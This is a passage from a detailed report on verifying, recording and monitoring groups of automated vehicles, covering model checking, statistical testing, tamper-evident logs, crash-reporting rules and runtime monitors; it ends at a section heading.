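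Some of the published deadlines seem inconsistent. According to the journal version, opening or closing a gap takes 5 to 15 seconds, a lane change 15 to 25, and closing up on the vehicle ahead 5 to 15. A join in the middle involves two gap changes, one lane change and one closing up, so it should take 30 to 70 seconds, but the verified property gives 50 to 90. The figures would agree if a gap change took 15 to 25 seconds, so this may be an error in the text. It does not affect the order of the steps. Kamali and colleagues put their model online, so a reviewer can check which durations it uses.

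### Why the number of vehicles matters

A platoon of four is small, and each added vehicle multiplies the number of possible joint states. If each vehicle can be in ten states, two vehicles have 100 joint states, eight have 100 million, and nine have a billion. With the 29 locations in the UPPAAL diagram, eight vehicles have about 500 billion combinations, not counting the clocks or the leader.

Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues (2018), in *Verifying and Validating Autonomous Systems*, used AJPF to check the cruise control of a single car, which took 32 minutes for 4,906 states. At that rate, 100 million states would take about 15 months. Most joint states are unreachable in practice, and a good tool skips them, but how many it can skip depends on how tightly the rules restrict the vehicles. Kamali and colleagues note that their method works for a platoon of any length if the examiner adds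 more vehicles to the model, but each run proves the result only for the length modelled.

The checked program also lacks procedures that a real platoon would need to keep the vehicles safe through a short communication delay and to dissolve the platoon after a long one. Adding them enlarged the state space so much that AJPF could not verify any property. The guarantees for joining and leaving therefore hold only when communication is reliable.

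### Reachability analysis

Positions and speeds vary continuously, so no tool can list them one by one, and reachability analysis works with ranges instead. Suppose a car starts somewhere in the first metre of a road and drives at a constant speed between 10 and 11 metres per second. After one second it must be between 10 and 12 metres along the road, and after five seconds between 50 and 56. If the ranges of two cars never overlap at the same moment, the cars cannot collide from any of their possible starting points. If the ranges overlap, a collision is possible but not certain, because the calculated range may be wider than the real one.

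*Verse* (Li, Braught and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that does this for groups of vehicles. The examiner writes each vehicle's decision rules in Python and supplies a lane map and a sensor, which determines what each vehicle can perceive of the others. Verse moves every range forward by a short time step. When a range includes a position where a vehicle's rules could make it change lane or brake, Verse adds a branch for that decision. It tests the safety requirement on every branch and never lists combinations of decisions that the vehicles cannot reach.

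In one scenario, a car that changes lane to avoid slower traffic shares three straight lanes with two cars that hold a constant speed. Verse confirmed in about 6 seconds that the cars stay at least a metre apart. Changing one line of the scenario made the lanes curved, and the same cars could then come too close after the first one moved left. Checking seven cars on five straight lanes took 90 seconds on a laptop. These times depend heavily on the method used to calculate the ranges. On a road network imported from a standard map format, checking three cars took 41 seconds with one method and 33 minutes with another. The slower method also produced wider ranges, which triggered decisions that the narrower ones ruled out, so Verse had to explore 49 states instead of 7.

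A braking test shows how accuracy changes as the group grows. Several vehicles drive in a line. The first brakes, and each of the others brakes when a vehicle ahead is less than 18 metres away. No vehicle may come within a metre of the one in front. Li and colleagues ran the test with Verse and with JuliaReach, an established tool that describes the ranges more precisely. The actual smallest gap is between 11.5 and 12.9 metres.

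| Vehicles | Combinations of driving modes Verse visited | Run time, Verse | Run time, JuliaReach | Gap proved by Verse | Gap proved by JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 of 9 | 1.8 s | 78 s | 11.13 m | 11.88 m |
| 3 | 7 of 27 | 6.2 s | 243 s | 7.70 m | 11.90 m |
| 4 | 11 of 81 | 21.5 s | 447 s | 4.26 m | 11.97 m |

Both tools found every case safe, and Verse was 21 to 42 times faster. But the gap Verse could prove shrank by more than 3.4 metres with each extra vehicle, because uncertainty about when each vehicle brakes accumulates down the line. If the loss continued at that rate, Verse could prove a gap of only about 0.8 metres for five vehicles and would report a possible violation, even though the vehicles would stop well apart. An operator whose fleet fails such a check may therefore have a good defence, and a more precise tool could show whether the fleet is safe.

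Errors in writing the model can also produce false alarms. The researchers used a program to translate a lane-changing scenario for JuliaReach, but had to add some conditions by hand. When they left out the condition that forces a car to change lane at the right moment, the model allowed the car to continue straight ahead, and JuliaReach correctly reported the resulting collision.

Checking that cars stay at least a metre apart would not catch the standoffs described earlier, because two cars that wait for each other forever pass the check. To catch them, an examiner would have to give each car a timer that runs while it waits for another, and treat a state as unsafe if every car in a circle of waiting cars has waited more than 30 seconds. Verse allows vehicles to have internal timers, but none of its published scenarios tests for a circular wait.

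Vehicles in Verse can influence one another only through distinct decisions, such as starting to brake or changing lane. Verse cannot represent a controller that continuously adjusts a car's speed to the car ahead, and real platoons depend on such controllers. Li and colleagues also describe their sensor model as simplified. It can include a fixed error, such as half a metre in another car's position, but not errors that depend on the light or the weather.

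### Statistical model checking

Simulation can include continuous controllers, because it only has to calculate one drive at a time. Bernardeschi, Lettieri and Rossi, in *Statistical Model Checking of Cooperative Autonomous Driving Systems*, modelled a platoon in which each vehicle constantly works out its target acceleration a from the leader and the vehicle ahead:

a = c·a_leader + (1 − c)·a_ahead − k₁(v − v_leader) − k₂(x − x_ahead + d)

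The first two terms mix the accelerations of the leader and the vehicle ahead. The third slows the vehicle if its speed v is above the leader's. The last slows it if its position x is less than the desired distance d behind the vehicle ahead. The constants c, k₁ and k₂ set how strongly the vehicle responds to each. The vehicles join in a different random order in every simulated run, and the examiner counts how often a requirement fails.

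The model is still greatly simplified, treating each vehicle as a point on a line and assuming that one leaving the platoon moves out of the lane instantly. Bernardeschi and colleagues state that the method never fully guarantees a property, but that more runs can raise confidence to any level the examiner chooses.

A standard result in probability, Hoeffding's inequality, gives the number of runs needed. Suppose the true chance of failure in one run is p, and the examiner estimates it by the share of N independent runs that fail. The chance that this estimate is wrong by ε or more is at most 2e^(−2Nε²). To keep that chance below δ, the examiner needs

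N ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

For an error of at most one percentage point (ε = 0.01) with 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), this gives ln(40)/0.0002, or 18,445 runs. The number of vehicles does not appear in the formula, so a platoon of 40 needs as many runs as a platoon of four, though each run takes longer. Halving ε quadruples the number of runs, to 73,778.

The method therefore works well for common problems. An examiner can find out overnight whether a junction jams on 3% or 8% of mornings. But it is useless for events with a one-in-a-million chance, which have less than a 2% chance of appearing in 18,445 runs. The examiner will almost certainly count no failures and report a rate of zero, give or take one percentage point, a margin 10,000 times as large as the true rate. Yet a fleet that provides 400,000 rides a week would encounter such an event about every two and a half weeks. With ε set to one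 in a million, the formula requires 1.8 trillion runs.

An examiner who only wants to show that the failure rate is below one in a million needs fewer runs. About three million independent runs without a failure support that claim with 95% confidence. If each run takes a second, that is five weeks on one computer. If one run fails, the runs no longer support the claim at that confidence, and the examiner has to plan for more.

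Importance sampling can reduce the number of runs much further. The examiner makes the rare event more frequent in the simulation and corrects for this in the estimate. Suppose a collision happens if and only if two braking messages in a row are lost, and each has an independent one in 1,000 chance of being lost, so the chance of losing both is one in a million. The examiner raises the loss rate to one in 10, so that both are lost in one run in 100. To correct for this, each collision counts as only (0.001/0.1)², or one ten-thousandth, of a collision. The expected result is still 0.01 × 0.0001, or one in a million. But 18,445 runs now contain about 184 collisions instead of probably none, which is enough to estimate the rate to within about 15%.

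The method requires the examiner to know what causes the rare event, because changing the loss rate cannot reveal a cause that the model omits. The probabilities must also be right. If radio congestion caused the first loss, it may well cause the second. If half of all lost messages are followed by another loss, the real rate of two losses in a row is one in 2,000, or 500 times the estimate.

### Simulating network delay

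Estimates like these need realistic figures for message delays. CADET, the simulation platform that Sharma and colleagues built, runs the driving software on real computers and delays the messages between them according to chosen profiles. In one experiment, a lead car makes an emergency stop and the car behind must brake in time. The second car either receives a braking message directly from the first or sends its camera images to a distant server that recognises the danger. The direct message typically takes 20 milliseconds and at most 50. The link to the server typically takes 30 milliseconds, but 100 in the slowest 1% of cases, and analysing the image takes the server another 30 to 50.

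At 20 miles per hour both arrangements kept the cars safely apart. At 40 and 60, the car that relied on the server came within the 10-metre safety limit before it began to brake, while the car with the direct message stayed more than 12 metres away. With the delays of the slowest 10% and 1% of transmissions, relying on the server led to collisions that a test using only the average delay would have missed. The larger image-recognition models were more accurate but did not prevent these collisions. A car at 60 miles per hour covers about 4 metres in 150 milliseconds and 1.3 metres in 50, so a few hundredths of a second matter.

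In a second experiment, a pedestrian stepped out from behind a lorry. In poor visibility, a car relying on its own camera typically detected the pedestrian too late, but a roadside unit with its own camera warned the car in time. When five to ten other vehicles also sent requests, the unit's analysis took more than 100 milliseconds, and longer still as more vehicles were added. The system could therefore fail at rush hour even though it would pass a test with one car.

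Sharma and colleagues repeated identical scenarios 20 times and found that safety measures varied by less than 5%. This shows that others can reproduce their results, which is valuable in a field where network conditions change from minute to minute. However, 20 runs are far too few to draw any conclusions about rare failures. The braking experiment also has only two cars. Its direct messages always arrive within 50 milliseconds, so it does not show what happens when a message is lost.

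### When the world departs from the model

Every result so far holds for a model, which may differ from the real road. In Kamali and colleagues' first model of the surroundings, a vehicle that tried to change lane always succeeded. Their program had no plans for a failed lane change, and model checking could not reveal the omission because lane changes never failed in the model. They found it only when they ran the program in a simulator, and then corrected both the model and the program. They acknowledge that formal verification cannot establish whether a model of the surroundings is appropriate.

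An examiner could avoid such assumptions by allowing every combination of perceptions. In the cruise control that Ferrando and colleagues studied, the car perceives whether it is safe to accelerate, whether it has reached the speed limit, whether the driver is braking and whether the driver is accelerating. Checking all 16 combinations after every action produced 4,906 states and took half an hour. They then assumed that the driver never presses both pedals at once and accelerates only when it is safe, which cut the check to 1,677 states and 8 minutes. The saving is larger in bigger systems and often decides whether a check is feasible, but the result now holds only if the driver behaves as assumed.

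They write the assumptions once, in a notation that a program can turn into both a model of the surroundings for the proof and a runtime monitor that raises an alarm when an event in the real system breaks an assumption. To test this, they changed the cruise control so that the driver could always override it. The requirement that the car is always eventually either safe or braking was then false in general, since a driver could keep accelerating into danger, but it was still provable under the two assumptions. In the simulator, unsafe acceleration could cause a crash, and the monitor reported the broken assumption as soon as the driver pressed the pedal.

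With this monitor, people can count violations of the proof's assumptions that would otherwise remain an unstated weakness. During testing, developers can correct the assumption and repeat the proof. On the road, the alarm could trigger a handover to a person or a backup system. But Ferrando and colleagues demonstrated the monitor for only one car in a simulator, and it does not distinguish harmless violations from dangerous ones. A driver who briefly touches both pedals triggers the same alarm as one who accelerates towards a queue. They also had not yet proved that the generated model always matches the written assumptions.

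The idea also applies to groups. The table lists assumptions from the studies above, each with a check that an examiner could request. The studies did not test these suggested checks.

| Assumption | Study | Possible check on the road |
|---|---|---|
| Every message arrives | Kamali and colleagues | Alarm if a request gets no reply within a set time |
| The leader handles one request at a time | Kamali and colleagues | Count of open requests in the leader's log |
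| A gap opens within 15 seconds | Kamali and colleagues | Time from the order to the open gap |
| A car misjudges another's position by at most 0.5 metres | Li and colleagues | Perceived position against the position the other car recorded |
| A braking message takes at most 50 milliseconds | Sharma and colleagues | Times of sending and receipt, on synchronised clocks |

The last two checks need data from two vehicles, so a monitor inside one car cannot carry them out alone. A monitor's usefulness also depends on what happens after it raises an alarm. In Kamali and colleagues' design, the platoon dissolves when communication becomes unreliable, but dissolving is one of the two procedures they had to leave out of the verified program. A monitor that detected that the proof no longer applied would therefore hand control to unverified code.

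### Questions for a reviewer

A regulator or insurer will usually receive a claimed proof as one piece of evidence in a safety case, the structured argument that a system is acceptably safe. Either can put these questions to the people who produced the proof without specialist tools.

- What exact statement did the tool check? "No collisions" is true of a fleet that never moves, so there should be at least one requirement that the vehicles make progress.
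- Did the tool check the code that will run in the vehicles, or a model of it? If a model, who made it, and for which software version? An update may invalidate the result.
- How many vehicles did the check include, and what supports the claim for larger groups? "The method scales" is a statement about the tool. It does not extend the proof.
- Which events cannot happen in the model? Lost messages, simultaneous requests, failed manoeuvres and human drivers who break the rules are the first ones to look for.
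- How large was the proved margin, and how does it change with one more vehicle? A margin that shrinks steadily may reflect the tool's imprecision, but the authors should be able to show that it does.
- For a statistical result, how many independent runs were there, and did the authors fix the number beforehand? What failure rate could those runs have missed? Where do the probabilities of delay and loss come from?
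- Can an outsider repeat the check from the published files and get the same answer?
- Which assumptions does the fleet monitor on the road, who receives the alarm, and has anyone verified what the vehicles do next?
- Does the check fail when it should? The reviewer can ask the authors to plant an error, such as deleting the rule that a vehicle waits for the leader's agreement, and to run the tool again. If it still reports success, the original result is worth very little.

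## Recording and reporting what the vehicles did

Once a fleet is carrying passengers, an examiner can compare its conduct with what the model allowed, but only if someone kept the records. Suppose two robotaxis from one fleet and a third from a competitor block a junction for six minutes without colliding. To explain the blockage, an investigator would want every record in the table below, but general rules require only some of them.

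| Record | What it adds | Who must keep it |
|---|---|---|
| DSSAD (data storage system for automated driving) | Whether the ADS was driving, and when it reached its limits | Manufacturers, under the UN rules of 2026 once these are in force |
| Crash recorder | Speed and braking around a crash | Manufacturers, where UN Regulation 160 applies |
| V2X messages, sent and received | Proposals, answers and warnings between vehicles | Nobody in general; kept by choice |
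| Control-centre commands | Routes, stops and road closures sent to the cars | Nobody in general; kept by choice |
| Remote-assistance exchanges | What the car asked, what the agent saw and answered, and how long it took | Nobody in general; kept by choice |
| Software versions | Which program, map and AI model each car and the control centre were running | Manufacturers for approved vehicle software, under UN Regulation 156; by choice for the control centre |

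A permit, a court or an accident investigator can still require a company to keep or hand over any of these records. Without such a requirement, the investigator can see most of the messages the vehicles exchanged only if the companies normally keep and share them.

Aurora's session logs and Waymo's exchange about the school bus show that some companies keep such records. For a blocked junction, the recorded times matter as much as the words. If both robotaxis were waiting for the same agent, the queue in the control centre may explain most of the six minutes. Remote assistance was still an outstanding item for the UN working group on automated driving in early 2026, according to a meeting summary on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that catalogues the group's documents.

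### The on-board recorder in the UN rules

The Data Storage System for Automated Driving (DSSAD) records what the automated driving system was doing and when. UN News (2026) reported in June that the new UN rules require a DSSAD in every automated vehicle, so that safety-relevant data is available for oversight. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the text, draft Regulation 185, on 30 July. It will count as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of the parties object.

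GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD guidance document* summarises the two sorts of data the recorder holds. The first is a list of time-stamped events, such as a person switching the ADS on or off, the vehicle leaving the conditions it is designed for, and the ADS starting a fallback response because it cannot continue normally. The second is a detailed time series, including the vehicle's motion and sensor information, which the recorder saves only around a triggering event such as a collision. The summary mentions neither V2X messages nor orders from a control centre.

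*Regulatory preparation for ADS approval*, by the British research organisation TRL, points out that the event list can confirm whether the automated driving system (ADS) was in control, which in Great Britain helps decide whether the company behind the system or the person in the car is legally liable. The time series helps an investigator work out what happened and compare the system's response with the one it should have made.

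Images belong to the second sort. The draft left open whether manufacturers must record them. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) lists a correction dated 16 April 2026 that made recording them mandatory from 7 seconds before the triggering event to 7 seconds after it. It lists the same correction for the parallel Global Technical Regulation, which is meant for countries such as the United States. GlobalAutoRegs also notes that the working party changed the data recording specifications again before the June vote, but doesn't give the wording. The 7-second figures therefore need to be checked against the final document, ECE/TRANS/WP.29/2026/137.

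The rules would record very little of what happened at the blocked junction. Nobody crashed, so a collision trigger would save no images or time series. The event list might contain a fallback response from one of the cars, or nothing if each ADS classified its state as normal waiting. Even if something had triggered the recording, it would cover only 14 seconds, about 4% of a six-minute blockage.

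The choice of trigger for heavy vehicles is still in dispute. GlobalAutoRegs' *Time-series data-recording triggers for heavy vehicles* (2026) summarises a paper by OICA, which represents vehicle makers, and CLEPA, which represents suppliers. They argue that a sudden deceleration, the activation of a safety system or the vehicle's last stop are unreliable signs of a crash, and that sudden decelerations happen too often for a recorder that must keep its data for several months. They would rely on a detected collision, with the airbag system or a new independent trigger as a supplement. That is reasonable for investigating crashes, but a recorder that ignores stops would hold no data on the standoffs and stoppages that investigators also need to examine.

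Other rules and standards have the same focus. California's Vehicle Code requires an automated vehicle to store sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision. SAE International's *Automated Driving System Data Logger* (2021), a voluntary recommended practice, defines a common record format for events that cross a trigger threshold. It was written for crash reconstruction, since the automated driving system may be the only source of information about a crash. In the European Union, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) already governs the approval of fully automated vehicles, so an observer there should start with that regulation and treat the UN draft as a sign of future rules.

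Investigators must also be able to read the recorded data. Under the UN guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, DSSAD data must be retrievable through an interface that follows a publicly available standard, whether the data is stored on the vehicle or elsewhere. An outside laboratory with the legal right to extract the data could then do so without the manufacturer's proprietary tools.

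### Putting several logs on one clock

Each vehicle timestamps its log entries using its own clock. At 20 metres per second (72 km/h), a clock error of 50 milliseconds misplaces a car by a metre, which can make a near miss look like a collision. An ordinary uncorrected quartz clock may drift by 20 parts per million, or 1.7 seconds a day, so after a day the same car would appear about 35 metres from its true position.

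The recorders required by law are of limited help. UN Regulation 160, in the 2021 text published on EUR-Lex, excludes the date, time and location of an event and the vehicle's identification number from the data it covers. An investigator can align the crash recordings of two cars that hit each other by matching the jolt of the impact, but if the cars did not collide, there may be nothing in the files to align them by. UN Regulation 157, an earlier rule for automated lane keeping, requires timestamps in the data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD) but accepts an error of one second, in which a car at the speed above travels 20 metres.

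Operators' own logs are usually better because the cars can take the time from navigation satellites, which is accurate to far less than a millisecond. The remaining error often depends on when the software applies the timestamp. Suppose one company stamps a camera image when the shutter opens, and another stamps it when its software finishes analysing the image 80 milliseconds later. Even if both clocks were perfect, positions in the two logs would differ by 1.6 metres for a car travelling at 20 metres per second. The investigator should ask each company what its timestamps refer to before comparing the logs.

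Messages between the cars provide a check, because no message can arrive before its sender has sent it. Suppose car A sends a message at 0 milliseconds by its own clock, and car B logs the arrival at 70 by its clock. B replies at 90, and A logs the reply at 60. The reply seems to have arrived 30 milliseconds before it left, so B's clock must be at least 30 milliseconds ahead of A's. The first message sets the upper limit, since B's clock cannot be more than 70 milliseconds ahead. In general,

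t₃ − t₄ ≤ offset ≤ t₂ − t₁

where A sends at t₁, B receives at t₂ and replies at t₃, and A receives the reply at t₄. The midpoint, here 50 milliseconds, is exact if both messages took equally long. If they did not, it is wrong by at most 20 milliseconds, or 40 centimetres at 20 metres per second. With thousands of exchanges, the investigator can take the highest lower limit and the lowest upper limit over a short period and narrow the range further.

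When cars from competing companies exchange no messages, as in Austin, the investigator has to align their logs in time using something both cars recorded. This can be a traffic light turning green, although a camera that takes ten pictures a second fixes the moment only to within a tenth of a second. The investigator can also shift car A's record of where it saw car B in time until it matches B's record of its own position. This works well if B braked or turned, but not if B was standing still, because its position didn't change. If B was moving at constant speed, an error in time looks the same as an error in position.

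How precisely the logs must be aligned in time depends on the requirement being checked. An error of one second won't change the result of a test for a circular wait of more than 30 seconds, except in borderline cases. A dispute about which of two cars yielded first may depend on a few hundredths of a second. If the cars began to brake 40 milliseconds apart and the alignment is accurate only to within 50 milliseconds, the investigator cannot determine the order from the logs and should leave it open in the report.

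### The size of the message log

A month of the V2X messages a vehicle sends would fit on an 8-gigabyte memory card, though companies may object that keeping every message would be impractical. This assumes the vehicle sends ten 300-byte messages a second all day, which comes to about 259 megabytes a day. A fleet of 1,000 such vehicles would send about 259 gigabytes a day.

Received messages take up more room. If each vehicle hears 50 others, the fleet's logs of received messages grow by about 13 terabytes a day, most of it copies. These copies are the best evidence of what reached a car, but the car could store just a 32-byte fingerprint of each message, of the kind described below, which would reduce the total to about 1.4 terabytes a day. The investigator would then match the fingerprints with the senders' full logs. If a sender refuses to provide its log, however, the investigator cannot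 recover the message's contents from the fingerprint alone.

Cost is therefore a weak reason for discarding messages after a few hours, but a better reason for limiting video, which takes up far more storage.

### Hash chains, signatures and outside custody

The operator usually holds the logs and may have the most to lose from them, so an investigator who receives a log weeks after an event needs some assurance that nobody has edited it.

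A hash function turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint, or hash, which is 32 bytes long in the common SHA-256 standard. Changing one character of the file produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same one. In a hash chain, the hash of each log entry also covers the hash of the entry before it:

hₙ = H(entryₙ, hₙ₋₁)

Suppose entry 5 reads "waiting for the car on the left" and someone later changes it to "waiting for a pedestrian". The stored h₅ no longer matches the entry. If they replace h₅ as well, h₆ no longer matches, and so on to the end of the log.

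An operator that controls the whole log could still recalculate every hash after the change. To make this detectable, each car sends its newest hash once a minute to a body that the operator does not control, such as a city or a court-approved archive. Each car sends 46 kilobytes of hashes per day. The hashes reveal nothing useful about passengers or software, but that body can later use them to confirm that a log is the same one that existed at, say, 14:03. The operator can then rewrite only the entries made since the last deposit without being detected.

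Digital signatures guard against a different fraud, in which someone presents one car's log as another's. Each car signs its entries with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. This protection depends on the key staying secret. If the operator can copy keys out of its own cars, it can sign any entry in any of those cars' names.

These methods expose changes made after the deposit, but not entries that were false when they were recorded. If a faulty sensor falsely detects a pedestrian, the car records the pedestrian, hashes the entry, signs it and deposits the hash, and the log passes every check. The log also passes if the designers of the ADS wrote a misleading label for a particular kind of stop.

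A log can also lack entries because the car never wrote them. Numbering the entries reveals a deletion from the middle of a deposited log, but not an event that the software failed to log or that occurred while the recorder was off. A partial remedy is to require an entry every second even when nothing happens, so that any gap is visible as a fault. Another is to compare logs. If car A and a roadside unit both hold a signed message from car B, and B's log has no record of sending it, then B's log is incomplete or someone else has B's key, though the comparison doesn't show whether the message was true. If one company runs both cars, the roadside unit's copy is stronger evidence than A's.

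### Cruise and the video of October 2023

The best-known failure of evidence in automated driving occurred without anyone altering a recording. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car also hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the crash as a side impact and pulled the car over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles per hour.

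Cruise staff presented the video to officials the next day. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) later said it had seen footage only up to the first stop. It learned of the second movement from another government agency, asked Cruise for the rest, and received it on 13 October. Cruise maintained that it had shown the full video. The DMV suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October.

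In January 2024, Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, reported that Cruise had played or tried to play the full video, but that poor internet connections probably kept some officials from seeing it clearly. More than 100 employees already knew about the dragging, and none pointed it out in the meetings with regulators. Cruise had planned to show the video without explaining it. The firm did not find that employees had set out to deceive anyone.

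Cruise's first crash reports to NHTSA did not mention that its vehicle had dragged a pedestrian, and in September 2024 the company agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty. Two months later it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation, and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

The video was genuine and complete, so a hash chain would not have helped. The regulators had difficulty because the company controlled the screen, the connection and the commentary. With its own copy, a regulator could have watched to the end, as many times as it liked, on the morning after the crash. So the examiner should ask for the file, covering the time until every vehicle involved has come to its final stop, and a written list of each movement, signed by a named person at the company. A fixed window may be too short. Fourteen seconds of images might not have included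 all of the dragging, depending on how long the car stood still first.

When an event involves several of its vehicles, the company could hand over a complete and authentic log from the car that behaved best and leave out the logs from the two that blocked it. The request should therefore specify a place and a period, and cover every fleet vehicle there during that period as well as the control centre's log.

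### Privacy, trade secrets and lawsuits

Images of a vehicle's surroundings show people who never agreed to appear in them, and a series of time-stamped positions can reveal where a passenger lives. The UN guidance covers part of this privacy problem. It allows a person in the vehicle to see on its display whether the automated driving feature has been on or off, but makes access to the timestamps subject to data protection limits.

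Manufacturers raise two further objections. In comments to NHTSA on the draft Global Technical Regulation, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents the American car industry, supported the regulation's ratification but warned about the amount of documentation it requires, because fleet performance data, incident analyses and root-cause findings could together reveal a company's technical approach in detail. The Alliance also fears that DSSAD data and safety records would become an extensive body of evidence against manufacturers in lawsuits, since American courts allow the parties in a civil case to demand a wide range of documents from each other.

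The Alliance asks for several protections:

- regulators should demand only the minimum information needed for the safety assessment
- everyone who sees confidential material, including government reviewers, should sign a confidentiality agreement
- the public should get redacted versions where appropriate
- existing trade-secret law should clearly apply to whatever companies submit
- courts should not treat a company's internal safety analyses as admissions

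The last request has merit because engineers may write less frankly about a fault if they expect a plaintiff's lawyer to read the memo. That reason is much weaker for the plain facts of an event, such as where a car stood, for how long, and what its operator told it to do. These facts are not design secrets, and a bystander could have observed the first two. A regulator can reasonably give more protection to the engineers' analysis than to the event log.

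Technical measures can reduce the conflict further. A company can blur faces and number plates in the copies it releases, and keep the originals under seal in case a court needs them. It can replace vehicle and passenger identities with codes that change every day, provided a trusted body holds the key. Deposited hashes also allow partial disclosure. To show what happened between 14:03 and 14:09, the operator can release the records for those six minutes and keep the rest of the day private. The examiner then checks that the released records fit between the hashes deposited at the start and end.

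When the vehicles belong to competing companies, each company may refuse to show the other its logs. A neutral examiner could receive both sets of logs under a confidentiality agreement, align them and release a single timeline of movements and messages. Neither company would then learn how the other's software reached its decisions.

### What operators must report

Most outsiders never see the logs and depend on reports. In the United States, the main duty to report crashes comes from NHTSA's Standing General Order of 2021, which the agency has since amended. The order applies only to the companies it names. The current version named 106, according to NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Notice and Request for Comment; Incident Reporting* (2026). The order covers a crash if it happened on a publicly accessible road and the automated driving system was engaged at any time from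 30 seconds before the crash until the crash ended.

| Report | What triggers it for a vehicle with an ADS | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Five-day | A crash with a death, a person taken to hospital, an airbag deployment, a vehicle towed away, or a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user struck | Five days after the company receives notice |
| Monthly | Any other crash with property damage, if the damage probably exceeds $1,000, no other vehicle was involved, or the automated vehicle struck something | The 15th of the following month |
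| Update | Materially new or different information on certain points, such as whether the ADS was engaged or the account of what happened | The 15th of the following month |

NHTSA expects about 5,425 initial reports a year on crashes involving an ADS, of which 2,810 would meet the five-day criteria. It estimates that each report takes a company two hours.

The amendments reduced paperwork, as intended, but they also removed two checks that an outside observer might have used. Companies no longer have to file a report for a month in which they had no crashes, so a missing report can now mean either that there were none or that the company failed to file. When a manufacturer and an operator both know about a crash, only one has to report it unless they hold different information, so an observer can no longer count on having two independent accounts to compare for omissions.

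NHTSA needs approval from the White House budget office to collect information under the order. Its last approval dated from March 2023 and ran for three years. The agency asked for an extension in March 2026, but in a later notice the U.S. Department of Transportation asked for a reinstatement instead, which suggests that the earlier approval had lapsed.

The larger gap is that only a crash triggers the reports in the table. Suppose a fleet loses contact with its control centre, and 100 cars stop in traffic for an hour without hitting anything. Passengers are stuck, buses cannot pass and an ambulance has to turn round. The cars have blocked lanes for 6,000 vehicle-minutes, and each has exceeded the illustrative two-minute limit by 58 minutes. The General Order does not require the company to report any of this. If one of the cars had rolled back into a lamp post and damaged it, the company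 would have to file one monthly report with NHTSA, covering only that collision.

The same is true of the smaller cases. The Miami Beach standoff would produce no report, and neither would the three cars stuck in Austin if none of them touched. The San Francisco standoff could produce one, but only because two of the Waymos made contact, not because the street was blocked. A researcher who counts joint failures in NHTSA's crash data will therefore find almost none, even if many occurred.

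NHTSA could ask for more. As part of its vehicle safety duties, it can legally require any person to file reports or answer specific questions, so it could question a fleet operator about a stoppage without waiting for a crash. But its mandate is to prevent accidents, deaths and injuries, which covers a stoppage that blocks an ambulance more clearly than one that makes a thousand passengers late.

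The UN rules, as written, are broader. Japan's representative, who co-chairs the drafting group, told the UN forum in March 2026 that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and in-service monitoring and reporting than on strict pass/fail tests. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the global version sets up monitoring and reporting for the life of the vehicles. The Alliance's comments describe the main parts of this reporting as periodic reports and reports of individual "occurrences", the most serious of which count as critical.

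The thresholds the Alliance discusses again concern harm to people and vehicles. One is an injury that needs medical attention, which the Alliance considers broad enough to include someone who buys a bandage at a pharmacy. The other is damage that leads to a tow, which it also finds unsuitable because minor sensor damage can leave an automated car undrivable. It would prefer thresholds that match NHTSA's. A stoppage without a crash would meet neither threshold, though a periodic report might still mention it. None of this binds American companies yet. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment; Proposal for a New United Nations Global* (2026) describes the next step, in which each country takes the regulation through its own national process and may decide that it cannot adopt it.

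California comes closest to making a stopped car reportable even when there has been no crash. In April 2025, its DMV released revised draft rules for comment that included reports on immobilised vehicles as well as on crashes. A separate state law, passed in 2024 and effective from July 2026, lets police officers issue a notice of noncompliance to the company when its car breaks a traffic rule. It also lets emergency services order a fleet to leave or avoid an area, and gives the company two minutes to pass that order to its vehicles.

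How well immobilisation reports show joint behaviour depends on the fields they contain. A hundred entries reading "vehicle stopped, later resumed" look like a hundred small faults. If each entry also gives the stop's start and end times to the second, the car's position and software version, and whether it was waiting for an answer from the control centre, an analyst can sort the entries by time and see that all 100 cars stopped within the same minute. A regulator could also set a trigger for group reports, for example requiring a single report within a day whenever ten or more vehicles from one fleet stop in traffic within ten minutes of each other.

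## Monitoring groups of vehicles on the road

A runtime monitor checks observations as they arrive, so it can report a blocked junction while the cars are still blocking it. Logs and incident reports reach an examiner only after the event. At each check, the monitor returns one of three verdicts on whether the vehicles have met the requirement: satisfied, violated, or not yet known.

### The three verdicts

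*The Infinite, in Finite Time* (Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor, 2026) defines the verdicts by considering every way a recording could continue. The verdict is "satisfied" if the requirement holds in all of these continuations, "violated" if it fails in all of them, and "not yet known" otherwise. A requirement that something bad never happens can therefore be violated, but never satisfied while the vehicles keep driving. A requirement that something good eventually happens can be satisfied but never violated, because it may still happen later.

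A deadline lets a monitor reach either a positive or a negative verdict. If a car must let a passenger out within two minutes, the verdict is "not yet known" only until the car has stopped in a safe place and unlocked its doors, or the time has run out. The rule "no circular wait ever lasts more than 30 seconds" has no end date, so the verdict is still "not yet known" after a year without a violation. To get a positive verdict on that rule, an examiner has to ask about a fixed period, such as September.

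A monitor can sometimes decide earlier if it has a model of what the vehicles may do next. *Predictive Varanus* (2026) describes a monitor that considers only the future behavior its model allows. If cars are programmed to always wait 40 seconds before trying to end a standoff, such a monitor can report a violation of the 30-second limit as soon as two of them start waiting for each other. A wrong model can lead to a wrong verdict, so *Exploiting Assumptions for Effective Monitoring of Real-Time Properties under Partial Observability* (2024) adds a fourth verdict for observations that contradict the model, similar to the alarms for broken proof assumptions described earlier.

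### Late and missing data

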